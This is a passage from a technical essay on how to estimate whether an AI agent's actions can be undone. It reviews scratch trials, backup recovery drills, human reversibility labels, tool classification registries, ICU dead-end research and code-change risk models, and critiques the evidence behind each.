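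Restricting the agent's permissions makes a trial safer but less informative. A bug could make the agent delete a real bucket instead of the scratch one, so the company should give it credentials that work only in a test area. But the agent will use different credentials in its real work, and these may let it delete backups that it couldn't delete with the test credentials.

A new object may also have different settings from an old one. The company can copy the settings it knows about, but it can't easily copy an object's history. For example, Wosar's next most common case is a victim who has encrypted backups but can't find the key. Restoring a scratch backup made this morning wouldn't reveal that problem, because everyone still has its key.

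Most of these differences make scratch objects easier to recover than real ones. A failed undo in a trial is therefore more likely to carry over to real objects than a successful one, unless the company keeps extra copies of its important data but not of scratch objects.

### Recovery drills

A recovery drill tests the undo on real data without taking the action. A company restores the backup of an existing file to a separate place and compares it with the original. If the restore fails, the company learns that this backup could not have saved the file, while still having the original. The separate place matters because a recovery can itself cause damage. *Failure Recovery*, a paper on cloud services, warns that a faulty recovery can spread a small failure to other machines until the whole service goes down.

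Drills can also avoid the bias that arises when people choose what to undo. IBM recommends restoring a random file from every computer every day, and fully recovering the most important systems every week. Because the files are chosen at random, the share of restores that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate among the files the drill covers. If 1 percent of backups are unusable, 300 random restores have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A company could do the same with files that staff have deleted on purpose, by picking one deletion in a hundred at random and trying to recover the file. This would produce examples of real deletions that can and can't be undone, without deleting anything else.

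Published failure rates for restores vary too much to serve as a starting estimate:

- The website Command Linux gives a restore success rate of 61 percent, citing a 2024 survey of 300 American IT decision-makers by the backup company Backblaze.
- A blog post by the storage company NetApp cites an unnamed survey in which 34 percent of restores failed.
- The backup company Veritas reports a success rate of over 99 percent for its own IT department, in material that promotes its product.

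The two surveys are second-hand, and all three companies sell storage or backup products. The sources may also define success differently, since a restore that takes a week could be recorded as a success in a company's job records but reported as a failure by a manager answering a survey. The monthly restores in the Backblaze survey were not random either. The most common reason for them was a request for an archived or deleted file, followed by a failure of the backup software. Still, the figures suggest that the existence of a backup is weak grounds for a score near 1.

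An estimator that checks only whether a backup exists could go wrong. A blog post by Vivian Voss describes a data loss at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, where a script was supposed to upload a database backup every day. After a software upgrade, the script uploaded empty files for several months, and the warning emails didn't get through. Trying to restore one of those files would have exposed the fault.

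Small drills have the same scale problem as scratch trials, and large ones are expensive. IBM notes that companies can seldom afford to repeat a failed full-scale test, so the first fault may hide a second. ISACA's *Ensuring Data Security* describes an organisation that still had not recovered its email system three days into a real recovery.

A drill also can't show whether the action would destroy the backup. An old version of a file may restore correctly today and still be lost when the agent uses the "empty" function on its S3 bucket. A scratch trial would show this. The trial estimates the probability p that the backup survives the action, and the drill estimates the probability q that a surviving backup of the real data works. If both estimates are right, the data is recoverable with a probability of at least p + q − 1, even if the two kinds of failure are related. With p = 0.98 and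 q = 0.95, that is at least 0.93. If the agent uses the "empty" function and there is no copy elsewhere, p is 0, whatever the result of the drill.

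## What can people's labels and written rules supply?

Scratch trials and recovery drills test one way of undoing an action at a time. People who know a system can often tell immediately whether they could undo an action, even one too risky to try. A company can use their answers as labels to train an estimator, or write them down as rules for each tool.

### Finding the point of no return in a recording

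People can label a recording after the agent has finished. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method for training simulated robots with few such labels. It calls a state irreversible if the agent can't get back from it to where it started. Every later state is irreversible too, because if the agent could get back from a later state, it could also have got back from the earlier one by going through the later one. A recording therefore starts with a reversible stretch and may end with an irreversible one, so the labeller only has to find the boundary.

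Suppose a recording has 1,024 states, and state 700 is the first irreversible one. The program first selects state 512, in the middle, for a person to label. The person labels it reversible, which settles states 1 to 512. The program then selects state 768, and the label "irreversible" settles states 768 to 1,024. The next states selected are 640 (reversible), 704 (irreversible), 672, 688 and 696 (all reversible), 700 (irreversible), and 698 and 699 (both reversible). These ten answers are enough to label all 1,024 states and identify the action between states 699 and 700 as the irreversible one.

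An IT desk could search its old logs in the same way, asking at each point whether it could still have recovered a lost folder, but it would need a separate search for each folder. If one search covered the state of the whole office, every state after the first email to a client would count as irreversible, and the deletion of a storage bucket an hour later would get no label of its own. Even a labeller who is right 95 percent of the time has only about a 60 percent chance of getting ten answers right, and one early mistake can mislabel hundreds of states.

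PAINT trains a classifier on the labels. During training, the agent gets its normal reward for moving to a reversible state, and R_min − ε for moving to an irreversible one, where R_min is the lowest normal reward and ε is an extra penalty. Suppose the classifier's score is within δ of the correct label, 0 or 1, in every state. Xie and colleagues prove that

Q_learned(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) − 2δ (R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

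where Q* is the expected total reward under the best policy, Q_learned is the same quantity for the policy that relies on the classifier, R_max is the highest reward, and γ is the discount applied to each step of delay.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a negligible ε, the highest possible value is 100. If the classifier's error is 0.01, the theorem bounds the loss at 200, which is more than the agent could possibly lose. For the bound to fall to 10, the error must be at most 0.0005 in every state, and a single confidently misclassified state breaks that condition.

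The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. The agent asks for a reset when the classifier's score for its current state falls below 0.5, and the person who resets it also answers the questions about the latest recording. In two simulated tasks, moving a mug on a table and inserting a peg, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets respectively, or about 100 in 3 million steps of training. This was up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods, which included *Leave no Trace* and a version of Grinsztajn and colleagues' precedence estimator. PAINT used about 1,000 labels in the mug task and 2,100 in the peg task, so a modest number of labels reduced resets more than the order of events alone did.

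The agent still entered irreversible states, and somebody had to put things back each time. PAINT can also make the agent act at random for a while after it asks for help, to collect more irreversible examples. This step made learning more efficient in a simulated maze. But an office agent that used it after destroying a bucket would keep taking random actions until somebody arrived.

The questions in the simulated tasks were also easy to answer, because a peg that has fallen off the table is out of reach and a robot on its back is stuck. But a person may not know whether a half-emptied bucket is recoverable. In the maze, the classifier marked every area away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. Xie and colleagues see this as an advantage because the agent had no reason to go there, but in an office gate these errors would be false alarms.

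### Blocking an action before it happens

People can also label actions as dangerous before any damage occurs. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari video games for four hours and block actions that would cause a catastrophe. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions. When the catastrophes were simple, the method prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the agent's network forgot earlier lessons as it learned new ones.

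Saunders and colleagues concluded that the method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments. Later research on robots has made better use of each intervention, for example by penalising the robot when a person steps in. But according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the operators of these systems generally still have to watch, decide when to intervene and supply the correction.

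Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agent actions are irreversible. If roughly the same rate holds in an office, a supervisor would have to watch about 125,000 actions to see 1,000 irreversible ones. At ten seconds per action, this would take about 350 hours, and many of the 1,000 would be emails that the supervisor has no reason to block.

When a supervisor blocks an action, they may mean that nobody could undo it or only that nobody wants it. The mentor's advice in the theorems on asking for help is ambiguous in the same way. Blocking can also keep a mistake from being corrected, because a supervisor who blocks an action in the false belief that a restore will fail never finds out that the restore would have worked.

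### Rating the effects of an action

Ratings are cheaper because nobody has to supervise a running agent. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, asked people to rate actions in mobile apps from screenshots. They first held workshops with 12 experts, who found that their initial three classes of reversibility were too simple. The final version has five:

- The user can undo the action in one step.
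- Undoing it takes several steps.
- Undoing it takes several steps within a time limit, such as two minutes to retract a message.
- The difficulty depends on the stage, as with an order before and after shipping.
- The user can't undo it without outside help, such as customer service restoring a deleted account.

A separate category covers what remains after the reversal, such as an editing history or a confirmation email. Much of this matches the actor, time limit and boundary that an estimator needs, but the last class doesn't specify whether the outside help would succeed.

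Fifteen participants recorded 250 action sequences on remote phones, using test accounts, and the researchers added samples from two existing datasets. They trained 16 annotators and gave each sequence to two of them, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on the class of reversibility in only 55.5 percent of cases, but they agreed on the overall impact in 95.0 percent. Overall impact had three levels: the agent may act alone, the agent should check with the user first, or the user should act personally.

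Chance could explain much of the 95 percent agreement. About 85 percent of the sequences had minimal impact, mostly because the existing datasets consist largely of browsing and searching. If the 95 percent figure covers all the sequences, two annotators who picked levels at random in those proportions would agree more than 70 percent of the time. Still, people seem to find it easier to say whether they want to be asked about an action than whether they could undo it.

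Annotators may disagree about reversibility partly because the classes overlap. An order that the customer can cancel only before it ships fits both the class for time limits and the class for stages. Annotators who chose different classes for it might have agreed on a simpler question, such as whether the customer can still cancel today. But rewording the question can't help when the screenshot lacks the necessary information. For example, a screenshot of a delete button often doesn't show whether the app has a bin.

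These reversibility labels are too unreliable to test a classifier well. The best language model tested matched the final labels 67 percent of the time. The two human annotators agreed in little more than half of cases, so some of the model's "errors" are probably mistakes in the labels.

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of labels, covering 4,939 actions on 193 websites. Trained annotators who had passed a test explored each site for up to an hour and assigned its actions to one of three levels. A SAFE action has only trivial effects. A LOW-risk action has minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart. A HIGH-risk action has significant or irreversible effects that may reach other people or involve legal, financial or ethical risks.

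The annotators took an action only when they couldn't otherwise judge its risk, and they could change the label after seeing the result. Some labels therefore record an observed effect, though seeing an effect doesn't test whether it can be undone. Three reviewers then checked the data and could return to the page in doubtful cases. The paper doesn't report how often raters agreed.

Annotators were supposed to label every state-changing action on a page, and any action they left unlabelled became SAFE by default. An overlooked delete button would so enter the training data as safe unless a reviewer noticed it.

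Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads screenshots, on 1,982 of the actions and tested it on the rest. The table shows the share of HIGH-risk actions it recognised before and after training.

| Test actions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New actions, mostly on sites seen in training | 20.2% | 83.2% |
| New sites of familiar kinds | 21.1% | 90.2% |
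| Rarely visited sites | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| New kinds of site (social and entertainment) | 22.3% | 66.8% |

Two thousand labels improved the model substantially, and most of the benefit carried over to new sites of a familiar kind. On new kinds of site, the model still missed a third of the HIGH-risk actions. Zheng and colleagues say that missing even one in 20 would be intolerable for payments and legal commitments.

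Some of the errors came from judging an action by the wording on the button. The model rated a "Checkout" button as HIGH risk, although it only opened the next page of a booking. An office agent's estimator could underestimate the risk of a button labelled "Archive" that deletes the original.

The HIGH label also mixes irreversibility with severity. It covers sending an email, but also posting a review, which the user can often delete, and scheduling a test drive, which the user can usually cancel. The label is reasonable for deciding when to ask a person, but a model trained on it doesn't learn φ. For a reversibility estimator, annotators would have to state separately how the user could undo the action and until when.

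### Declaring how each tool behaves

With written rules, people don't have to label every action separately. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Servers, the programs that offer these tools, can attach hints about whether a tool only reads data, may destroy something, or interacts with the outside world. Under the standard, nobody should rely on these hints without trusting their source. Waghmare and Sufi add that the hints don't directly specify how to undo an action, who has permission to do so, what a compensation would cost, or how long a deleted item remains recoverable.

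Zhai and colleagues assign each tool to one of four classes. *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. *Reversible* ones have an exact inverse, *compensable* ones have an acceptable remedy, and *irreversible* ones have neither, or have one only at prohibitive cost.

The formal definition of the first class covers any action that has the same effect when done twice as when done once. Deleting a bucket fits that definition, so the formula alone would group deletion with the harmless actions. Only the accompanying text, which requires that the world stay unchanged, excludes it.

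Zhai and colleagues define the *reversibility ratio*, ρ, as the share of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. If 9 of an agent's 12 tools are, ρ is 0.75. They infer that a run of n steps will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n steps that are difficult or impossible to undo, which here means at least 25 in a run of 100. This holds only if the agent uses the other three tools for at least a quarter of its steps on average. An agent that reads 99 files and sends one email takes only one step that is difficult or impossible to undo.

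Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and attach a suggested policy to each.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known remedy gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
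| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without a person's approval |

R1 applies only if an action meets all three conditions for exact restoration. The scale mainly measures how much the agent can repair without help, so the order of the classes doesn't follow φ. A file that the IT desk can restore perfectly in five minutes is R3, while a flight that the agent can cancel for a fee is R2, even though the agent doesn't get the fee back.

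Each tool starts with the class of its most serious effect, and further rules can lower the class for particular inputs. A database tool that can run any command might be R4 in general and R0 for a narrow set of simple queries. Checking for the word SELECT isn't enough to identify those queries, because a SELECT query normally reads data but can also call a function that changes something. A tool that the classifier doesn't recognise is classed as R4 unless a trusted source supplies hints about it.

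This handles differences in the input, but the input may omit a decisive fact. For example, a command to delete a file includes the names of the file and its storage bucket, but not whether versioning is on. The company has to supply that fact in a local exception. It can also declare that the agent will save a copy first, which can lower an edit of a private file from R4 to R1. If the program can't confirm that the copy exists, the original class applies. No exception can lower the class of an action that discloses information to outsiders.

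### What the registry's figures measure

Waghmare and Sufi have compiled a registry that classifies 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, including 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. They drafted and checked it with the help of AI. There are several measures of the registry's reliability, but some that look like accuracy rates are not.

In a review of 150 tools, Sufi rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. But he had helped to write the paper, and he made 139 of the ratings by approving AI suggestions in batches. The review therefore compares two sets of AI-assisted judgements that may both be wrong even when they agree, and nobody has established which is right when they differ.

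The 51 percent match rate understates agreement across the whole registry, because the sample deliberately included every tool in the small R1 and R2 classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the rate to about 74 percent, mainly because most tools are in R0, where the registry's labels rarely differed from the review's.

The registry put 31 tools in R1, the class in which an agent may act first and notify someone afterwards. Sufi kept only one of them there and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4. Claims of exact restoration were by far the most disputed, although some of the disagreements arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether an automatic notification counts as an effect.

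In a second comparison, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints that servers supply into classes for 481 tools. The class differed from the registry's for 118 tools. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33. Some of these differences come from the translation. It never assigns R2, so its class had to differ for all 13 comparable tools that the registry puts in R2. It also assigns R1 to a tool that stays within a closed system and is marked as not destroying anything, even if nothing has saved the earlier state.

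If a gate refers every tool rated R2 or higher to a person, using the hints instead of the registry would change what it does for 61 tools. It would let through 20 that it would stop under the registry, and stop 41 that it would otherwise let through. Ten tools with a read-only hint are rated R4 in the registry. Either the hints or the registry ratings must be wrong for these tools, or the two cover different effects, and we can't tell which from the comparison.

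The program also passed all 738 checks of its rules. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks confirm that the code follows the rules but would not catch a mistake in them, such as wrongly putting the "empty" function in R1.

Only the recovery experiments tried to undo anything. For Git and SQLite, a small database program, Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools in 16 situations, each with two sample texts:

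- The registry put a Git commit in R1 because a documented command, the soft reset, undoes it. Apart from losing the markers of an unfinished merge, the command had a second weakness. If a colleague had added a later commit, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.
- Creating a database table is R2. Deleting the new table restored the earlier state in the simple case. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained. If somebody had added a row in the meantime, the deletion destroyed it.
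- Changing a database entry is R4, because the tool makes the change permanent before it returns control. The agent could still put the old value back if the program had saved it beforehand. When somebody else had changed the same entry later, the safeguard left that newer value alone.

Given the Git result, the rule needs a condition, such as "R1 unless a merge is pending". The last result is the opposite case, because an action by a tool in the most severe class could be undone once something had saved the old value. Neither result gives an error rate. Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to test particular claims, and six tools chosen that way are weak evidence about the other 530.

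They also replayed old agent runs to see how often a gate based on the classes would interrupt. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have interrupted 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22 percent, to ask a person. A rule based only on whether a call reads or writes would have interrupted 1,895. The gate stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, while the read/write rule stopped it in 18. Stopping the other 11 depended on treating web access as a possible leak, so they aren't evidence that five classes work better than two.

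### Scoring a written undo

Kang and colleagues also rely on handwritten rules, but their system, POLAR, looks for a specific way to undo each call. For each tool that changes something, a person called the curator records one or more of five relations:

| Relation | Score for the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | w |
| The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if it holds now, otherwise 0 |
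| Another tool partly makes up for it | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the curator's confidence in the rule, between 0 and 1. Before a call runs, the program searches the rules for a sequence of undo steps and checks any conditions against the current data. The sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, and the gate blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

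Suppose an airline's agent wants to change a passenger's baggage and flight. The baggage change is reversible under a condition that currently holds, with w = 0.99. The flight change has a compensation with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, so it scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The sequence takes the lower score, 0.855, and the gate allows both changes. If the agent also wants to email the passenger a travel certificate, that step scores 0, so the whole sequence scores 0.

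Taking the lowest score means that one irreversible step gives the whole undo a low score, however many easy steps there are. But it doesn't account for how small chances of failure add up. If an undo needs ten steps and each works independently 90 percent of the time, the score is 0.9, but all ten work only 35 percent of the time.

The curator sets the weights by judgement, and the gate can depend heavily on them. In a set of logged airline decisions, every decision had at least one candidate action that passed a threshold of 0.50, but only 37 percent had one that passed at 0.70. Kang and colleagues didn't test whether an undo that scores 0.85 works more often than one that scores 0.75.

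The tests of POLAR used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six language models as agents. The table shows how much the gate changed the average task reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Each average covers up to 150 runs and excludes those that ended in technical errors, which in a few cases were more than half of the runs.

| Tasks | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5 27B |
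|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.111 | +0.182 | +0.110 | +0.109 | −0.073 | −0.119 |
| Retail | −0.100 | +0.029 | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.242 | −0.209 |
| Telecom | +0.038 | +0.053 | −0.053 | 0.000 | +0.020 | −0.060 |

Rewards rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The largest gains were for weaker agents in the airline tasks, where the two agents that did best without a gate lost reward. In retail, the gate often refused returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, even though customers can legitimately ask for them. Kang and colleagues suggest these refusals as a plausible reason for the losses.

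Kang and colleagues also compared POLAR with a critic, a second language model that judges each proposed call, adapted from an earlier method called InferAct. POLAR earned a higher reward than the critic for all six agents in the airline tasks, but in only two of the 12 other combinations of agent and task set. The critic saw more of the conversation, which may have helped it recognise what the customer wanted. Because they tested their own adaptation, the result is only weak evidence about InferAct itself.

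The search for an undo may have contributed nothing to the airline gains. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues removed every relation except exact inverses. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so this version refused nearly every call that would change anything. It still raised Qwen3 8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments. A weak agent may do better just because it changes fewer bookings.

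Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm either. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, and nobody labelled which of them would have been harmful or unwanted. The program also didn't carry out the undo sequences it found, so they remain the curator's hypotheses. If the curator records that uploading a saved copy reverses a deletion, but forgets that the "empty" function also destroys the saved versions, the gate could approve the call with a high score.

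### A belief about recovery or a tested recovery

Agreement between raters and accuracy on held-out labels both measure how consistent the labels are, so neither can reveal a mistake that all the raters share. Suppose ten engineers label the deletion of a versioned bucket as reversible because they all wrongly believe that versioning protects it. A classifier could learn to predict their labels without error, and an agent that relied on it when deleting the bucket would still destroy the data. Collecting more labels from people with the same belief would not expose the mistake. The same applies if a language model writes the labels.

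A label that names a way to undo the action is easier to check than the bare label "reversible". The company can try the named method on a scratch object, and a single failure shows that the rule needs a condition, as with the unfinished merge in Git. The label "irreversible" is harder to confirm because an untried method may work, but one successful restoration disproves it.

Missing an irreversible action usually does more harm than raising a false alarm, so a company with limited time should test the "reversible" labels first. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, these are the 31 tools in R1, and trying to undo what each one does would probably have been more informative than another 148 ratings.

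An estimator can use both people's labels and test results if the records keep them separate. Suppose a company picks 40 of an engineer's "reversible" labels at random, tests them, and finds that 30 hold up. Her untested labels of the same kind should start with an estimate of about 0.75. The company might give this starting estimate the weight of four trials, three successful and one failed. If the next label passes all 16 tests, its estimate rises to (3 + 16) / (4 + 16) = 0.95. If it fails the first two, its estimate falls to 3 / 6 = 0.5. The weight of four is a choice. The tests must use the same permissions, settings and delay that the agent will face at work.

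## What can records of past incidents teach?

Records of past incidents provide negative examples without anyone having to repeat the harm. If one company deletes a storage bucket and can't recover the data, other companies can learn from that without deleting their own. Hospitals have some of the most detailed records of this kind, because staff write down each patient's condition, treatment and outcome.

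### Medical dead-ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The records give 44 measurements for each four-hour period, along with the doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Fluid and drugs each had five dose levels, so doctors had 25 possible treatments in each period.

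A *dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do next. A treatment that leads to one is irreversible in the sense that it removes the patient's chance of recovery, not in the sense that it prevents a return to an earlier state.

Two neural networks learn from the records. The D-network receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. The R-network receives 1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The D-network learns a value for each treatment a in state s:

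Q_D(s, a) = E[ r + max_{a′} Q_D(s′, a′) ]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum picks the best treatment available there. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the exact value satisfies

−Q_D(s, a) = F + P + M

F is the probability that the patient dies at the next step, and P is the probability of entering a dead-end. M is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best possible care. So −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a.

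Suppose a treatment carries a 10 percent risk of immediate death and a 30 percent risk of a dead-end, and otherwise leads to a state where 20 percent of patients die even with the best care. Then −Q_D is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

The maximum keeps later mistakes from lowering the D-network's value for a treatment. If one patient dies after poor care but others in the same state recover after better care, the earlier treatment keeps its good value. The same distinction matters in an office, because losing a folder in a botched restore isn't evidence that the deletion was irreversible.

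Fatemi and colleagues then limit how often a policy may choose a treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

In the example, the policy may choose the treatment at most 48 percent of the time. It may never choose a treatment that is certain to end in death. This rule is too lenient for an office agent. If a deletion had an 80 percent chance of permanently destroying data, the agent could still carry it out 20 percent of the time and would lose the data 16 percent of the time.

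*Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) describes how Cao and colleagues applied the rule to text. Their method makes a language model less likely to choose words that lead to an undesired text. They relax the definition of a dead-end to include any state from which the bad ending follows with at least a chosen probability, β.

### How early the warnings came

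Fatemi and colleagues tested the networks on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. A true dead-end has a Q_D of −1, but the program raised a red flag when the median Q_D over the 25 treatments fell to −0.25 and the R-network's median fell to 0.75. These thresholds gave the fewest errors.

The program flagged more than 12 percent of treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6 percent. At 48 hours, it flagged 2.7 percent of the patients who died and 0.2 percent of the survivors. If these rates apply to the whole test group, it flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived at that point.

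The flags also don't identify dead-ends. In another analysis, Fatemi and colleagues followed 151 patients from 24 hours before their first flag, which could come from a looser "yellow" threshold, to 16 hours after it. Of these patients, 77 survived, which is impossible from a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a red flag as an exact dead-end. The cap on treatments would do little at these values, since it still lets a policy choose a treatment with a Q_D of −0.25 up to 75 percent of the time.

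The networks also rated several alternative treatments above the ones doctors gave around the time of the first flag. This is weak evidence that the alternatives were better, because the ratings come from the networks under test and nobody tried the alternatives on those patients.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) tested the method again on 6,188 patients from a newer database. The method scored only 0.66 at separating patients who died from survivors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's improved version scored 0.79 and raised its flags about 10 hours earlier on average.

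The improved version penalises high values for treatments that rarely appear in the records, and it rates each treatment by the average of its worst outcomes instead of all its outcomes. Either change alone raised the score to about 0.77. The new version also flagged survivors earlier, so part of its lead comes from flagging patients sooner in general. Killian and Ghassemi had also worked on the original method, so this was not an independent replication.

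### What a recorded outcome means

Some of the recorded deaths followed a decision to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues treat the last entry before an expected death as the end of the record, which can be when staff disconnect life support or the patient asks to stop. Such cases are common enough to matter. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) found 973 patients receiving only comfort care among those it selected from the same database.

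A network trained on patient records could learn to classify a state as hopeless because doctors had given up on patients in that state. Similarly, IT staff may close a recovery request as "not recovered" because the owner stopped asking, even though a backup exists.

A program that imitates doctors can also copy their withdrawal of care, a fault called "toxic mimicry". *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tested two models on a newer database without retraining them. The model that relied on past treatment patterns scored 0.10 on a measure of sensitivity, where lower is better, and the model based on patients' physical condition scored 0.01.

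Sicker patients also receive different treatment from healthier ones. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained treatment policies on 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry. In one standard evaluation, a learned policy seemed to outperform the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But the patients' outcomes partly reflected how ill they had been on arrival. After Rhee removed the part of the outcome predicted by severity on arrival, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain.

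The same bias could affect dead-end discovery, though Rhee didn't test this. If an IT desk runs a disk repair tool only on badly damaged disks, most of its uses will end in data loss, and an estimator may attribute the losses to the tool. A full description of each disk's condition would prevent this, but tickets rarely include one.

The penalty that Killian and colleagues added doesn't solve this problem. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), such cautious algorithms reduce guesswork about rare treatments but can't recover causal effects that the data don't identify. The review also notes that a recorded action may be an order that nobody carried out. Similarly, an office log may contain a delete command that failed.

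### Scoring code changes before release

Software companies also learn from outages. At Meta, experts review every serious fault that affects users and identify what triggered it, often a change to the code. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on these reviews to score the risk of each change before its release. Of the 855,282 changes in the training data, 1,981 (0.23 percent) had caused an outage.

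Meta holds back the riskiest changes when an outage would be especially damaging. It holds back 5 percent of changes at weekends and up to 50 percent in busy periods such as Black Friday. An engineer whose change is held back can wait, make it less risky, or ask a manager for an exception.

Abreu and colleagues tested the models on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which caused outages. The table shows the share of outages each model would have caught.

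| Share of changes held back | Logistic model | Language model trained on past outages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding back 5, 10 or 50 percent of changes at random would catch the same percentage of outages. The logistic model, which had already been in production for more than nine months, uses about a dozen facts, such as the number of files in the change, the author's experience and whether a file had been involved in an earlier outage. The language model reads the change's title, test plan and code. It also did better than the local logistic model in a second part of the company. When each model held back 5 percent of changes there, the language model caught 21.9 percent of 160 outages and the logistic model caught 11.9 percent.

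Even a useful model raises many false alarms when outages are this rare. At the 5 percent level, the logistic model would have held back about 9,050 changes to catch 57 outages, or roughly 160 changes for each outage. Meta can accept this because most changes can wait until Monday. An office worker who had to approve 160 actions to prevent one loss would probably stop reading the requests.

The results at Amazon's Prime Video look much better. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that its model caught 78.8 percent of harmful changes in data from 2024, and that 92.6 percent of the changes it flagged were harmful. About 5 percent of changes there cause incidents. If the test data had the same rate, the model would flag about 43 of every 1,000 changes, 39 of them harmful. A trial alongside real releases was planned but had not started.

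### Adding the uneventful cases

A file of incidents contains only failures, so an estimator trained on it alone would predict failure every time. Meta and Prime Video also have records of harmless changes. A company can add harmless actions from its logs, but the mixture then doesn't reflect how often failures happen. Abreu and colleagues trained on five harmless changes for every harmful one, although the real ratio was about 431 to 1.

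Statisticians call this *case-control sampling*, and they can correct for it if they know how the sample was drawn. Suppose the training data includes a share τ₁ of all harmful actions and a share τ₀ of all harmless ones. The odds of harm in the sample are then τ₁/τ₀ times the real odds. A logistic model predicts the logarithm of the odds:

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of harm, the x's describe the action, and the β's are the weights. Multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to their logarithm, so the sampling changes only the intercept, β₀. If b₀ is the intercept fitted to the sample, the corrected one is

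β₀ = b₀ − ln(τ₁ / τ₀)

Suppose a company with Meta's numbers keeps all 1,981 harmful changes and draws 9,905 of the 853,301 harmless ones at random. Then τ₁ is 1, τ₀ is 0.0116, and the correction is ln(1 / 0.0116) = 4.46. If the model gives a change a 50 percent chance of being harmful, its log odds are 0. Subtracting the correction gives log odds of −4.46, or a probability of 1.1 percent.

The correction subtracts the same number from every score, which leaves their order the same, so Meta can hold back the riskiest 5 percent of changes without it. But without the correction, a gate that stops any action with more than a 2 percent risk would treat this change as having a 50 percent risk and stop it.

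The correction requires the real rate of failure, which an incident file doesn't contain. A company can count the actions in its own logs, but nobody knows how many actions were taken in total by the companies in a public collection of incidents. Rates also differ within a company, so the model in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) lets teams with different outage rates set their own thresholds.

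The formula also assumes that every incident is equally likely to be in the file. Suppose companies report half of all lost customer databases but only one in 100 lost internal wikis. Database losses will then look 50 times more common, relative to wiki losses, than they are. Correcting the intercept doesn't fix this error, because the error is in the weight for the type of data.

### Harm without irreversibility

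An outage record shows that a change did harm, but not that the change was irreversible. Engineers can often remove a faulty change and restore the old code exactly. A model trained to predict outages therefore learns more about severity than about φ.

The bias can be large. Suppose companies delete 1,000 buckets, and the data in 400 of them is unrecoverable. Only 5 percent of the buckets in both the recoverable and unrecoverable groups hold anything people still need. People notice the 20 permanent losses of needed data, and the companies report them all. Staff restore the other 30 needed buckets, but three restores take so long that customers complain, so the companies report those too. Permanent losses make up 87 percent of the 23 incidents on file, although only 40 percent of all the deletions were permanent.

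The other 380 permanent deletions would be equally good negative examples, and they harmed nobody. They are missing from the incident records because nobody tried to recover the data. The random recovery attempts on deliberately deleted files, described earlier, would identify some of them.

### Reports arrive late

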